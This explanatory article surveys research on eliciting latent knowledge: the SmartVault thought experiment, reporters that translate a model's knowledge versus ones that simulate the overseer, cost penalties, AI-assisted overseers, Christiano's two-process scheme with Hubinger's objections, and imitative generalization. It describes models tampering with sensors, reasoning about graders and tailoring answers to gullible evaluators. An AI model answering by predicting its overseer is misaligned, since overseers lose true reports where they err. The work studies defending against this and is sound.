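# Making an AI's Overseer Too Costly to Simulate

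## How a model can answer by predicting its overseer

Developers train many AI systems by having an overseer mark the model's answers, then adjusting the model until its marks improve. The overseer can be a person, a team of people or another AI system. A model can get good marks either by answering from what it has worked out about the world or by predicting what the overseer would say and giving that answer. Both methods give the same answers when the overseer is right. They differ when the overseer is mistaken, and those tend to be the cases in which people most need a true answer.

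Since about 2020 a small group of researchers has asked whether developers could solve this problem by making the overseer harder to predict. Training tends to favour solutions that need fewer parameters or less computation, and developers can deliberately strengthen that tendency. If predicting the overseer took more of either than reporting what the model has worked out, training might settle on honest reporting. The overseer might be harder to predict because it has AI assistants, because it has adopted the model's own learned picture of the world, or because nobody knows in advance who it will be. Much of the vocabulary for this discussion comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded, and from a story about a diamond that ARC published in December 2021.

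### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a diamond in a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even a sophisticated robbery if used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system uses a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, scores each forecast by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

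Some of the plans are simple enough for the owner to follow, but the owner must judge the rest by the forecast footage alone. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal may mean that the diamond is there, or that the plan swaps in a fake or tampers with the camera. The forecasts look alike and get the same score, and a more powerful search will find more of the bad plans. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan might beat any set of cameras, and partly because an owner who must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

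The predictor is a better source of information than the camera. It could hardly have forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft unless its computation somewhere represented the theft. An owner who could ask that computation "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject every such plan without understanding how the tampering worked. The part of the system that takes these questions is called the reporter. ARC's design attaches it to the predictor as a second output, so that it can use everything the predictor has already worked out about the situation. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter that conveys the information in the predictor's state.

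The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering. They train the reporter to give their answers to questions they can answer with confidence, and hope it will still answer correctly about plans nobody can follow. ARC at first found this plausible, but then described a reporter that would do well in training and still give wrong answers about those plans.

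### Two reporters with one score

Suppose the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on some of the others. Given the early footage and the actions, it computes how likely the values of the other variables are and uses the result to predict the later footage. Suppose the people who write the labels also think this way, with a net of their own. ARC grants that real neural networks are messier, but it wants a training method that works even in the worst case, so the argument needs only that a predictor could work like this.

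The two nets use different variables. The human net might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It finds the diamond among the points and answers with the human value that matches its location. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, the translator gives that answer regardless of what the footage shows.

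An overseer simulator uses only a small part of the predictor's net, the actions and the footage. It runs these through a copy of the human net to work out what a person who saw the footage would conclude. If a person would conclude that the diamond is safe, it answers that the diamond is safe. ARC calls this reporter the human simulator. The term "overseer simulator" also covers overseers who are not human, or not only human.

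Christiano wrote the difference down in symbols in another 2021 text, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let q be a question and ω the observations. P(s | ω) stands for the probabilities that the human's model gives to each possible course of events s after seeing ω, and P′(s′ | ω) is the same thing for the AI's model. Then, with the notation slightly simplified:

overseer simulator: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

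direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Answer turns a set of beliefs into a reply, and c is a dictionary that converts the AI's description of events into the human's. Both reporters need Answer, but the translator also needs c, while the simulator also needs P. For example, a camera might show a cat because there is one in the room, or because the camera was hacked and the room is empty. The AI's model distinguishes these two situations, and c converts each into the correct human description. The simulator concludes "there is a cat" in both cases.

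The two reporters agree on any question that the overseer judges correctly (assuming the predictor also has the facts right), because the overseer's belief is then true. If the training set contains only such questions, both reporters reproduce every label, so the loss, which training tries to minimize, is zero for both. Christiano had described this tie earlier under other names in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), where the "intended policy" answers honestly to the best of the model's ability and the "instrumental policy" answers in whatever way earns a low loss.

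*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the tie as a theorem. In its example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer are both optimal policies in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. In general, if an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it assigns no probability to that outcome and depends on the training method being indifferent. It doesn't cover a developer who has some further reason to prefer one agent, such as its size or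 speed.

Large language models have no separate predictor and reporter, so the SmartVault maps onto them only loosely. They do seem to have the basic abilities needed to simulate an overseer. OpenAI, in work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported in March 2026 that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks are graded and overseen over the course of some of their reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model a reward-seeker if it targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers wanted. Reasoning about a grader still falls some way short of giving the grader's answer when the model itself has better information.

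A small experiment by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, comes closer to that. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check one-digit sums that a user had supposedly solved. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was, so accepting wrong sums scored higher when the evaluator was gullible. When each prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility, six of nine training runs produced a model whose answers followed the description. When told that the evaluator was strict, the models accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. The experiment shows that a model can fit its answers to the evaluator it is told to expect. It does not show that bad rewards create sycophancy, because the model accepted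 47.4% of wrong sums before any training.

### What each reporter costs

Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to break the tie by charging reporters for the resources they use. One possible charge is for description cost, the number of bits (roughly, of parameters) that it takes to specify a reporter. Another is for answering cost, the computation a reporter uses on one question. A reporter can be cheap by one measure and dear by the other. A short program may run for a year, and an enormous lookup table answers at once. In ARC's pseudocode the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters stands in for description cost, and running time measures answering cost. Training then minimizes

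total = loss + λ × cost

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily the cost weighs. Take λ = 0.1, the value in ARC's pseudocode, and invented costs of 5 and 8:

direct translator: 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

overseer simulator: 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

Training that finds the minimum loss produces the translator, but it would produce the simulator if their penalties were swapped. Increasing λ doesn't change which one wins, because λ multiplies both penalties. If λ is too large, the minimum is instead a reporter that answers "yes" to everything, since its penalty is close to zero.

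So the matter comes down to an inequality:

cost of translating the predictor < cost of simulating the overseer

Does it hold for the overseers that developers have now? And if it does not, can they make it hold by changing the overseer?

A quick argument suggests that simulating the human is already harder than translating what the predictor knows. A simulator has to specify a whole human way of modelling the world, while a translator has to specify only how each human concept shows up in the predictor. A simulator also has to work through the human's reasoning from footage to conclusion, while a translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. Both points weaken as the predictor grows, because the translator has more to look through while the simulated human stays the same size.

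They also become weaker if the predictor already contains a good model of people, as it will if it forecasts people's behaviour. A simulator can reuse that model, so specifying the simulator may take little more than a pointer to it. Description length must therefore measure only what a reporter adds to the predictor. ARC focused on simulators that contain their own model of the human, because a method that prevents reuse would not affect them.

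### How many mistakes a penalty can absorb

The arithmetic so far assumed perfect labels. Suppose instead that the overseer sometimes gets an answer wrong, in a way that someone who knew the overseer could have foreseen. The simulator copies the mistake and loses nothing. The translator gives the true answer and pays for it. Call this extra loss E. The translator now wins only if

E < λ × (cost of simulator − cost of translator)

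In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3. If mistakes add 0.4 to the translator's total, it rises to 0.9. The simulator's total is 0.8, so the simulator is selected even though it uses more computation.

Only predictable mistakes count toward E, because random ones, such as a misclick, hurt both reporters equally. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. This doesn't rule out using a penalty to discourage simulators, because "robustly capable" here means exactly optimal for the training objective, without any penalty. With a penalty, training gives up a little accuracy for a reporter that is penalized less, and a small enough E does no harm. Results in practice are also better than the theorem suggests. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trains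 on a weaker one's labels, the stronger model avoids some of its supervisor's mistakes, though not all.

Christiano and colleagues estimate how small E has to be from the amount of training data needed. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it takes a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion. They doubt that honest reporters will need little data, since the hard cases are the ones where translation is complicated. They also warn that some ways of reducing the data needed, such as sharing parameters with the predictor, may favour the simulator.

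ARC is nevertheless fairly hopeful about reducing errors. It would start with a more forgiving loss, because training for exact imitation rewards a simulator for matching quirks of human phrasing that a translator cannot match. ARC would generate an alternative to each answer and give the reporter a loss of 1 only if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. It could also train an AI critic to point out how a human label might be wrong, then keep only the labels people remain confident in. Finally, it could look for the few examples that push the reporter hardest toward the simulator on questions where the simulator and translator disagree, and recheck or discard them.

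Rechecking looks adequate against occasional slips. Mistakes that every available person makes are harder, because rechecking repeats them, so catching them depends on the critic. ARC expects the critic's job to be easy for a system that can predict both the truth and the human's judgment. But the critic is also a model trained by overseers, and something has to make it report errors that they cannot see. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated label errors as the central obstacle for sufficiently powerful systems. ARC ranks them below the tie between answering truthfully and predicting the overseer, because that tie would remain even if every label were right.

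### Excluding a simulator and pricing one out

Changing the overseer can raise either term of the simulator's penalized total, its loss or its penalty.

ARC's first attempt at better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then write the labels. For example, the camera might have a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. An observer who sees the footage and the actions happens to check numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives the wrong answer and gets a higher loss than the translator, so the new labels rule it out.

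Some simulators still match the operator's labels. A reporter could do the best inference it can with human concepts, which amounts to checking all hundred vulnerabilities, and it would find number 9. But if the vault's AI later finds an attack that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to any human, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. Any set of labels has this problem, because some process produces the labels, and a reporter that reproduces that process will match all of them, including the mistaken ones. Each better overseer can exclude simulators of earlier overseers, but it cannot exclude a simulator of itself.

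Overseers can only discourage a model from simulating them by making simulation harder than translating what the model knows into an answer. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano suggests that if the process the overseer uses to gather observations is complex enough, either to describe or to run, the honest answer could end up being the simpler one.

Changing the overseer may expose an existing simulator, make simulation take more computation, or both. If the overseer gets a second, hidden camera, its labels will reveal errors in a simulator that models only the first. But simulating the new overseer takes little more computation if the predictor can forecast the second camera's footage, because the reasoning is the same with one more input. Giving the overseer a long calculation to run doesn't make simulation harder if its verdicts stay the same, since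 a simulator can skip the calculation. The difficulty of simulation depends on the least computation a reporter needs to match the overseer on the training questions, which may be far less than the overseer uses.

Making the overseer arbitrarily complex does not work either. An overseer who judged by a thick manual of pointless rules would be hard to simulate, because the simulator would have to contain the manual. But the translator, which gives true answers and has no manual, would fail to match labels based on those rules, so E would rise too. The added complexity has to lead the overseer to the truth, so that the translator can match the labels without becoming more complex itself.

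## The case for overseers helped by AI

AI assistance is the most obvious way to make an overseer both more complex and more accurate. An overseer who consults AI systems should make fewer mistakes, and a simulator of that overseer has to predict the systems' contributions as well as the person's judgment. Supporters also expect simulation to take more computation as models improve, because the assistants improve too. Christiano worked out most of this case in 2021, partly in ARC's report and partly in a separate quantitative proposal.

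### Labels that a simulator gets wrong

Christiano and colleagues strengthen the overseer step by step and ask each time which reporters still match every label. Labels from an operator who planned the tampering rule out a reporter that simulates an unaided observer. They don't rule out one that does the best inference it can with human concepts, because it does no worse than the translator. Suppose the operator hacks the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly, it must have found the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches as hard will find it too. If the predictor misses the hack, the translator gives the same wrong answer as this reporter.

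The operator can write better labels because she has information that the reporter has to work out. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies a similar principle to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The method adds a second channel to the model, the observer, which answers questions about how the ordinary channel, the assistant, behaves. The correct answers come from judging samples of the assistant's output that the observer never sees, so an observer that only produced plausible descriptions would score worse whenever the assistant did something unexpected. The trained observer can recover facts about the assistant's behaviour that the assistant does not reliably report when a user asks it directly. The method works because developers can sample the assistant's behaviour, but no such sample would show whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

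ARC's next overseer therefore gets AI assistants. They help the operator form hypotheses, design experiments and follow arguments, which ARC calls "doing science", and she uses what she learns to plan the tampering and write the labels. Several proposals describe how to train such assistants safely. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions for AI assistants and combines their answers. All of these proposals rely on dividing a task until people can check the smallest pieces. ARC wanted to know whether any problem would remain if they succeeded and the assistants honestly reported what they found, so it assumed both.

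With this help the operator can learn the physics behind the transistor attack, carry out such an attack during training and label it correctly. A reporter that uses only the concepts people had beforehand will answer that the diamond is safe, however well it reasons, so the new labels rule it out. A simulator that reasons as well as it can with everything the assistants could teach people still fits the labels. It will fail on attacks that depend on something they could not teach. ARC thinks such attacks are plausible because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than assisted science can.

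The surviving simulator has to reproduce a person directing a research effort by AI systems, which is a much bigger task than reproducing an unaided person watching a video. The case for helped overseers depends on how much harder the bigger task is.

### Simulating models of the same size

A neural network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output. Suppose the overseer consults one assistant as large as the model in training before giving a verdict. A simulator that reproduced the assistant's work step by step would use all its computation on that, leaving none for the person or the footage. The overseer could also consult many assistants, which could consult others. If the overseer splits a question into ten parts and each assistant splits its part into ten more, the verdict draws on 110 runs of the model, which a reporter cannot fit into one run of the same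 model. The translator doesn't need to simulate them, because it reads the predictor's finished state, which is the same however many assistants the overseer consulted.

Christiano gave this as his main reason for expecting a helped overseer to be harder to model. He suggested that a network would have to find some trick to do it, such as working out the equilibrium of a game played by several systems as capable as itself. Giving the overseer more evidence, such as extra footage or more witnesses, would make the labels more accurate but add much less difficulty, because that evidence is part of the world the predictor already models. When readers questioned him about the proposal, Christiano said that amplification was probably the only way to add meaningful complexity that would keep growing with the model.

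Simulating an unaided person step by step takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes. Giving the overseer AI assistants addresses this problem, because if the assistants grow with the predictor, so does the computation needed to simulate the overseer.

A model may not need to simulate its overseer step by step, though, since it might learn to guess what a long consultation would conclude. Christiano allowed for this, and did not think that a good trick would necessarily take a huge number of bits to specify. The scheme also needs assistants that answer honestly, which is what training is supposed to produce. Supporters of amplification hope to produce honest assistants by induction. People would check the weakest assistants directly, those assistants would help oversee slightly stronger ones, and each generation would pass its honesty on to the next. If one generation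 learned to simulate its overseers instead of answering honestly, later generations would learn from its answers.

### Two labelling processes

Christiano considers a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what happens afterwards, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. He proposes labelling the answers in two ways. In the simple process, a person on the scene says what happened. In the complex process, people gather everything they can, including camera footage, other people's accounts and computer records, consult AI systems, and make their best judgment. If someone were blackmailing Alice, the person on the scene might notice nothing unusual, while the complex process might uncover the threat.

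Developers then assemble two sets of training data. The small set contains only questions that they believe the simple process answers correctly. The large set contains all of those, plus some cases where the simple process makes a mistake that the complex process catches. Christiano suggests that these extra cases could number about a tenth of the small set, and that some could be hypothetical. For example, a generative model could invent a blackmail plot that the labellers would know about from the start.

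A simulator of the simple process gets the extra cases wrong, so the large set excludes it. The translator and a simulator of the complex process both match every label, and the outcome depends on which of them is easier to learn. Christiano measured this in bits, with figures that he made up to illustrate the argument. Every candidate needs the same picture of the world, which takes N bits, perhaps a trillion. The additional costs are:

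- 1,000 bits for a simulator of the simple process
- 2,000 bits for a simulator of the complex process
- 10,000 bits for the translator

The translator is complex because it must specify how natural language connects to everything in the AI's model of the world, whereas a simulator can reuse the representation of people already in that model.

On these figures, a stronger overseer would not make the model honest. Describing a simulator of the overseer would take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, but describing a translator would still take five times as many. Training that prefers the shorter description will therefore produce a simulator.

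### How the translator could pay for itself

Christiano's way around this relies on the fact that the translator's 10,000 bits describe how words relate to the world, and a model needs much the same information to predict what people will say when they are right. He would give the model two parts that produce answers: an answering part, which training fits to the labels, and a checking part, which must agree with it on the small set. His argument treats the parameters as chosen at random in two stages. The first stage sets both parts and half of the world model, but no facts about how people answer questions. The second stage sets everything else, and repeats the draw until the two parts agree on the small set. If the answering part is a translator and the checking part simulates the simple process, they will agree only if the people in the world model use language correctly. Christiano puts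 the chance of that at 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000. Repeating the draw shifts the probability of all the failed draws to the few that succeed, making each of those 2 to the power of 10,000 times more likely. Since each bit halves the probability, this exactly offsets the 10,000 bits needed to specify the translator.

Ordinary training would probably not find this compressed form by itself, because a model that stored its knowledge of people this way would have to solve a hard search problem every time it answered a question. Christiano wanted to do that search during training, and hoped that alternating gradient steps could approximate the repeated draws.

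The refund alone produces only a tie. The translator and the simple simulator together cost 11,000 bits, and subtracting 10,000 leaves 1,000, the same as for a simple simulator by itself. Christiano did not think that the method could do better than this, because it can refund at most what the translator costs. The complex process breaks the tie, because its labels rule out the simple simulator as the answering part. The remaining combinations cost the following amounts on top of N:

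| Answering part | Checking part | Bits to specify | Refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator | Complex simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Complex simulator | Complex simulator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Complex simulator | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Complex simulator | Simple simulator | at least 2,000 | under 1,000, by assumption | over 1,000 |

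The cheapest combination has a translator as its answering part, so the model gives honest answers. Write H for the translator's cost, S and C for the costs of simulating the simple and complex processes, and R for the refund. The translator beats the complex simulator if

H + S − R < C

With a full refund, R equals H, so the bits needed for translation cancel out and the condition is just S < C. The helped overseer only has to be harder to model than the unaided one. This is the best argument for the two-process scheme, because ARC sees no obvious upper limit on H. Even if translation took a million bits, the overseer would not have to take more than a million bits to model, as long as the small set was rich enough to refund the full million.

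The 1,000-bit margin in the example also limits how many mistakes the labels can contain. If the translator gives a mistaken label a probability of one in a thousand, it loses about ten bits on that label, while a simulator that predicts the mistake loses almost nothing. About a hundred such mistakes would use up the whole margin, however large the dataset is.

### Where the ledger can fail

Christiano described his assumptions as somewhat heroic. The main ones are:

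- The complex process makes no mistakes on the large set that a simulator could predict.
- The small set is rich enough to determine how people use language correctly, so that the refund covers the translator's full cost.
- The complex process takes more bits to simulate than the simple one. Christiano's biggest worry here was that an efficient simulator of the simple process might need tricks just as complicated. If both took 2,000 bits, the translator's total would rise to 2,000 and its lead would disappear.
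- The two simulators agree on the small set without much coincidence. Otherwise a complex simulator paired with a simple one would earn a large refund of its own, and a refund of more than 1,000 bits could make this pair the cheapest. Christiano expected the two to agree easily, since both processes usually give the same answers to easy questions, but he called the assumption dicey.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the idea with Christiano, tested the refund in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) by looking for simpler models that would exploit it. Hubinger left out the complex process and considered only whether the refund could produce a tie.

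Hubinger began by asking whether the translator needed a refund at all. A predictor that models people must contain a lot of information about natural language, and the translator might reuse it. He found this very plausible but described cases in which it fails. If the predictor models people neuron by neuron, the translator may have no easy way to read off the meanings of words. If it models how people turn their beliefs into words, it will include their errors, and a translator that copied that part of the predictor would become a simulator.

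Models that don't translate can also save bits by setting a demanding condition on the second stage. Hubinger describes a simulator that leaves the entire world model to the second stage and requires only that it be logically consistent. A translator can set the same condition and require agreement as well, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency already determines much of how people use language, then requiring agreement saves fewer bits and doesn't fully offset the translator's complexity. In Christiano's example, the translator can fall 1,000 bits short and still be favored over the complex simulator, so it would lose if the overlap exceeded a tenth of the bits that agreement saves.

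In a harsher version of the problem, a model could require its second stage to predict one half of every training example from the other half. That condition might determine most of the world model, including nearly everything about language, and leave no savings to offset the translator's complexity. Hubinger called this probably the most fatal problem for the original scheme. He proposed checking the condition on all possible inputs instead of the training set, so that a model could not exploit the data it would later be trained on.

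But people cannot answer every possible question, so the check has to skip questions that they would not understand. This creates a loophole that Hubinger named "rocks for brains", in which the second stage fills the world model with people who understand nothing. The check then skips every question, the two parts never have to agree, and no combination earns a refund for agreeing. Hubinger thought this was basically fatal to the revised scheme, which left two versions, each with a fatal problem. He saw one possible way out, to define a set of basic factual questions without referring to a model of people, so that filling the world model with people who understand nothing would not switch off the check.

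Two other problems seemed more manageable to Hubinger. The second stage might choose people who always act to prevent some complicated event, because a world without that event is easier to describe. A modified procedure gave the honest model a factor-of-two advantage against this. The penalty on a model may also depend on how its parameters are divided between the stages. A penalty on the sum of squares, for example, favours spreading them evenly. He suggested architectures that could grow as needed, with a penalty proportional to their size.

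These objections apply only to the refund, and AI-assisted labelling is still as useful as before for excluding simulators of weaker overseers. Without the refund, however, simulation again takes 2,000 bits and translation takes 10,000. A supporter of helped overseers then has to find another way to offset the bits translation needs, or show that assistance can make simulation take many more.

### Charging for bits or for computation

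In the comments on the online version of ARC's report, a reader argued that AI assistance does keep making the overseer harder to simulate. ARC had treated the complexity of the simulated human as fixed while the predictor grew. The reader objected that this human has learned as much from AI helpers as the computing budget allows. More computation for the predictor should therefore mean more for the helpers, and the human they teach should become harder to imitate. ARC had already made a similar allowance when discussing computation time, and the reader asked why it had not done the same for complexity.

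One of the report's authors agreed that the same reasoning applies to both costs, but concentrated on computation because developers could plausibly find a source of computational difficulty that grows without limit. The author was less sure they could do the same for description cost, because the best account of the world that people can reach through science may be limited in complexity.

The second reason is that the assistants would probably share the predictor's parameters, since training a large separate set for them would be expensive. A reporter attached to the predictor could then use those parameters without adding them to its own description length, and a short instruction could specify a long consultation. For example, "run the predictor on these hundred subquestions" takes few bits to write but a hundred runs to carry out. Assistance of this kind therefore adds little to the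 description length and a lot to the computation needed to answer.

The author also thought that developers could use a very large amount of computation for each label, because few high-quality labels would be needed to rule out the bad reporters. Suppose that training the predictor takes as much computation as a trillion of its runs, and that developers use another 1% for labels, which is enough for ten billion runs of AI assistance. If 10,000 labels are enough, each can use a million runs. With a million labels, each can use 10,000 runs, and with a billion labels, ten.

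The argument therefore depends on needing few labels, and ARC's report expresses doubt that an honest reporter could be trained on little data in the hard cases. Both views can be right if most of the labels take little computation. In Christiano's two-process scheme, about one label in eleven corrects a mistake by the simple process, and the rest only have to agree with it. A simulator that could recognize the easy questions would need the full computation only for the difficult ones. If each difficult label took a million runs, the simulator would still need about 90,000 runs per question on average to reproduce the overseer's work.

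A penalty on computation also needs no refund, because it does not penalize the translator for its 10,000 bits. The translator only has to be quick to run. Developers would still have to limit size, to keep out huge tables of stored answers. They would also need training questions on which the simulator cannot avoid the long computation. The author did not think the two penalties differed in kind, and did not hold strong views about it.

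If Christiano and colleagues at ARC were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would push debate, amplification and related methods as far as they could to improve human understanding, and would train reporters under several different penalties on complexity and speed. They thought that better-informed overseers, combined with deliberately tricky inputs, might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. But they expected that the whole package would almost certainly fail for large enough models that run their own learning or planning processes while computing an answer.

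## The case for overseers who take over the learned world model

An overseer with AI assistants still learns about the world through something like ordinary science. ARC feared that gradient descent would find some knowledge that assisted science could not reach with the same amount of computation. Christiano had proposed a way to avoid this problem in 2020, more than a year before ARC's report. Developers would search directly for a description of the world that people find plausible and that helps them make good predictions, and the overseer would adopt it. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, call this imitative generalization.

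AI assistants are supposed to make the overseer harder to simulate. An overseer who had adopted the predictor's entire world model might be quite easy to simulate, but a reporter that simulated her would cause no harm, because her answers would be true.

### Searching for a description

Christiano starts with a forecasting problem. Suppose developers have a set D of past questions with known outcomes, and want forecasts for a new set D′ about the coming years. They would usually train a network on D and run it on D′. But many networks fit D equally well, and which one training produces depends on technical matters, such as which has the smallest parameters or is easiest for gradient descent to find. Christiano saw no reason to expect that network to draw the conclusions a sensible person would draw from D, and he came to see this as a safety problem.

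If D were small, a person could read all of it and forecast D′ herself. If D′ were large, people could forecast a random sample of it, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. The network would only get questions like those it had trained on, where networks are reliable, and people would make the extrapolation from past to future. But D may contain billions of examples, far more than anyone can read.

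Christiano therefore adds a document z, a few pages of background material that the person takes as given while answering. It might contain methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions, and estimates of important quantities. The best document is

z* = the z that maximizes log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is the human's prior, the probability she gives to z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability she gives to the true answer y to question x if she accepts z, and the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D. The prior favours documents that people find plausible, and the sum favours documents that help them predict the answers. Each person only has to consider one example at a time.

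A search may try millions of documents, so people cannot score them all. In Barnes's version the procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various documents are, and how likely various answers are if a given document is true. They compare pairs, because few people could put a number on the probability of a long text.
2. Developers train one network to imitate the judgments of plausibility and another to imitate the judgments of answers.
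3. A search uses the two networks to find z*. As the search moves, people judge the new candidates and developers retrain the networks on them, so that neither network has to score documents unlike those it learned from.
4. People use z* to answer a sample of the questions in D′, and a final network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

One reader asked whether the answering network could itself store facts about D and bypass z. Christiano replied that it would gain nothing, because it is trained only to match what a person who accepted z would say. Anything learned from D has to go into z, where people can judge it.

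Christiano meant z to express uncertainty, even though the formula seems to pick out a single theory. For example, z might contain the belief that a disease's reproduction number is between 2 and 3. Barnes also insisted on this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). log P(z) then becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in z have moved from the person's prior beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the second term averages the fit over the theories in z according to their weights, the best z is exactly the set of beliefs that Bayes' rule would give someone who had read all of D.

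### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people who label them know what dogs are but cannot tell breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. In the labelled photos, D, every husky happens to be on snow. In D′, some are on grass. A network trained on D may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", and it would then mislabel the huskies on grass.

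Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, and another describes it as any picture with a lot of snow. Barnes gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the method chooses between them. Count the cost of each candidate in bits, where a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. Suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of one in a thousand and the snow description one in a million. Suppose also that with either set of instructions they give the right label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 husky photos, which costs about 15 bits altogether:

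wolf-like dog: 10 + 15 = 25 bits

snow: 20 + 15 = 35 bits

The search picks the wolf-like description. People who follow it will recognize a husky on grass, and the final network learns from their labels.

A reader of Barnes's explanation noticed that it introduced the human's judgments as probabilities and then treated them as logarithms. Her definitions now use log probabilities throughout. Adding raw probabilities would give each candidate 90 points for its fit to the photos and at most a thousandth of a point for its prior, so the human's sense of what is plausible would have almost no effect on the score.

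The fit to the data can still outweigh the human prior, because the prior counts once and the fit adds up over every example. If snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to wolves, people following the snow instructions might give the right label a probability of 0.99. The 100 photos would then add only 1.5 bits, and the snow description would win with a total of 21.5 bits against 25 for the resemblance. A richer description could beat both, for example that huskies look like wolves and the photographer always found them on snow. It would predict the labels as well as the snow description, and people would find it much more sensible. So when a bad rule predicts well, the method protects against it only if the search also finds a plausible description that predicts about as well.

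### Why simulating this overseer would be harmless

ARC's report applies the method to the SmartVault. There, z is a change to the human's Bayes net, and the search looks for one that people find plausible and that improves the forecasts of a person with AI assistants. Suppose the vault's AI has found the attack that relies on a fact about transistors that scientists with AI assistants never discovered. An operator who has adopted z* knows the fact, can stage the attack in training, and labels it correctly. A reporter that simulates the best-informed scientists answers that the diamond is safe, so the new labels rule that reporter out. A reporter that simulates the new overseer still matches every label, but it correctly answers that the diamond is gone.

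In Christiano's notation, imitative generalization changes the human's beliefs, P, until they agree with the AI's, P′. If it succeeds, the overseer simulator and the direct translator give the same answer, so it no longer matters which one training produces. If it succeeds only in part, the simulator gives wrong answers wherever the predictor has information that z leaves out.

This addresses a kind of ignorance that better sensors cannot fix. Friedl and colleagues distinguish two ways a fact can be hidden from the people asking about it. Neptune was hidden from most astronomers in 1846 because they had no telescope like the one Johann Galle used. But a drone's operator may receive the same laser measurements as the drone and still be unable to tell an object's shape from them. The operator needs a better way to interpret those measurements, and z is supposed to provide it.

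The human prior also counts against simulators directly. A candidate z could include the rule that the diamond is wherever a person watching the footage would believe it to be. A penalty on size or running time might favour this rule, since it might be short and quick to apply, but people would reject it as an account of where diamonds are. Barnes told AXRP that there is little reason to think a network's built-in biases favour a model of the world over an agent that reasons about how it will be scored.

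A simpler scheme would train a model to make predictions and explain them, penalizing explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions themselves using z, so a z that sounded good but was wrong would score badly.

The method could also help settle debates that depend on large amounts of past data. In the interview, Barnes gives the example of two AI debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by tracking energy or forces. Each says that its approach has worked better on past problems, and neither has a more basic argument. The judge would have to go back through all the past problems for every such dispute. Imitative generalization goes through them once and records the lesson in z, which the debaters can then cite. When a reader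 asked whether this made debate safer or only more capable, Barnes said that the two were hard to separate. Without z, developers would have to either refuse to rely on answers drawn from large amounts of data or hope that they were right.

Even if z is perfect, the final network could still occasionally give a catastrophic answer, because it is trained. Suppose people check its answers to N questions and then let it answer 10N more. If it gave a catastrophic answer at random once in every 10N questions, it would have about a 90% chance of passing the checks and about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe afterwards. Christiano accepted this objection from readers. The method guarantees good answers only on average, so something else has to deal with rare failures. He still thought the method was progress, since without z people could not even tell which answers were bad.

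### A description too large to judge

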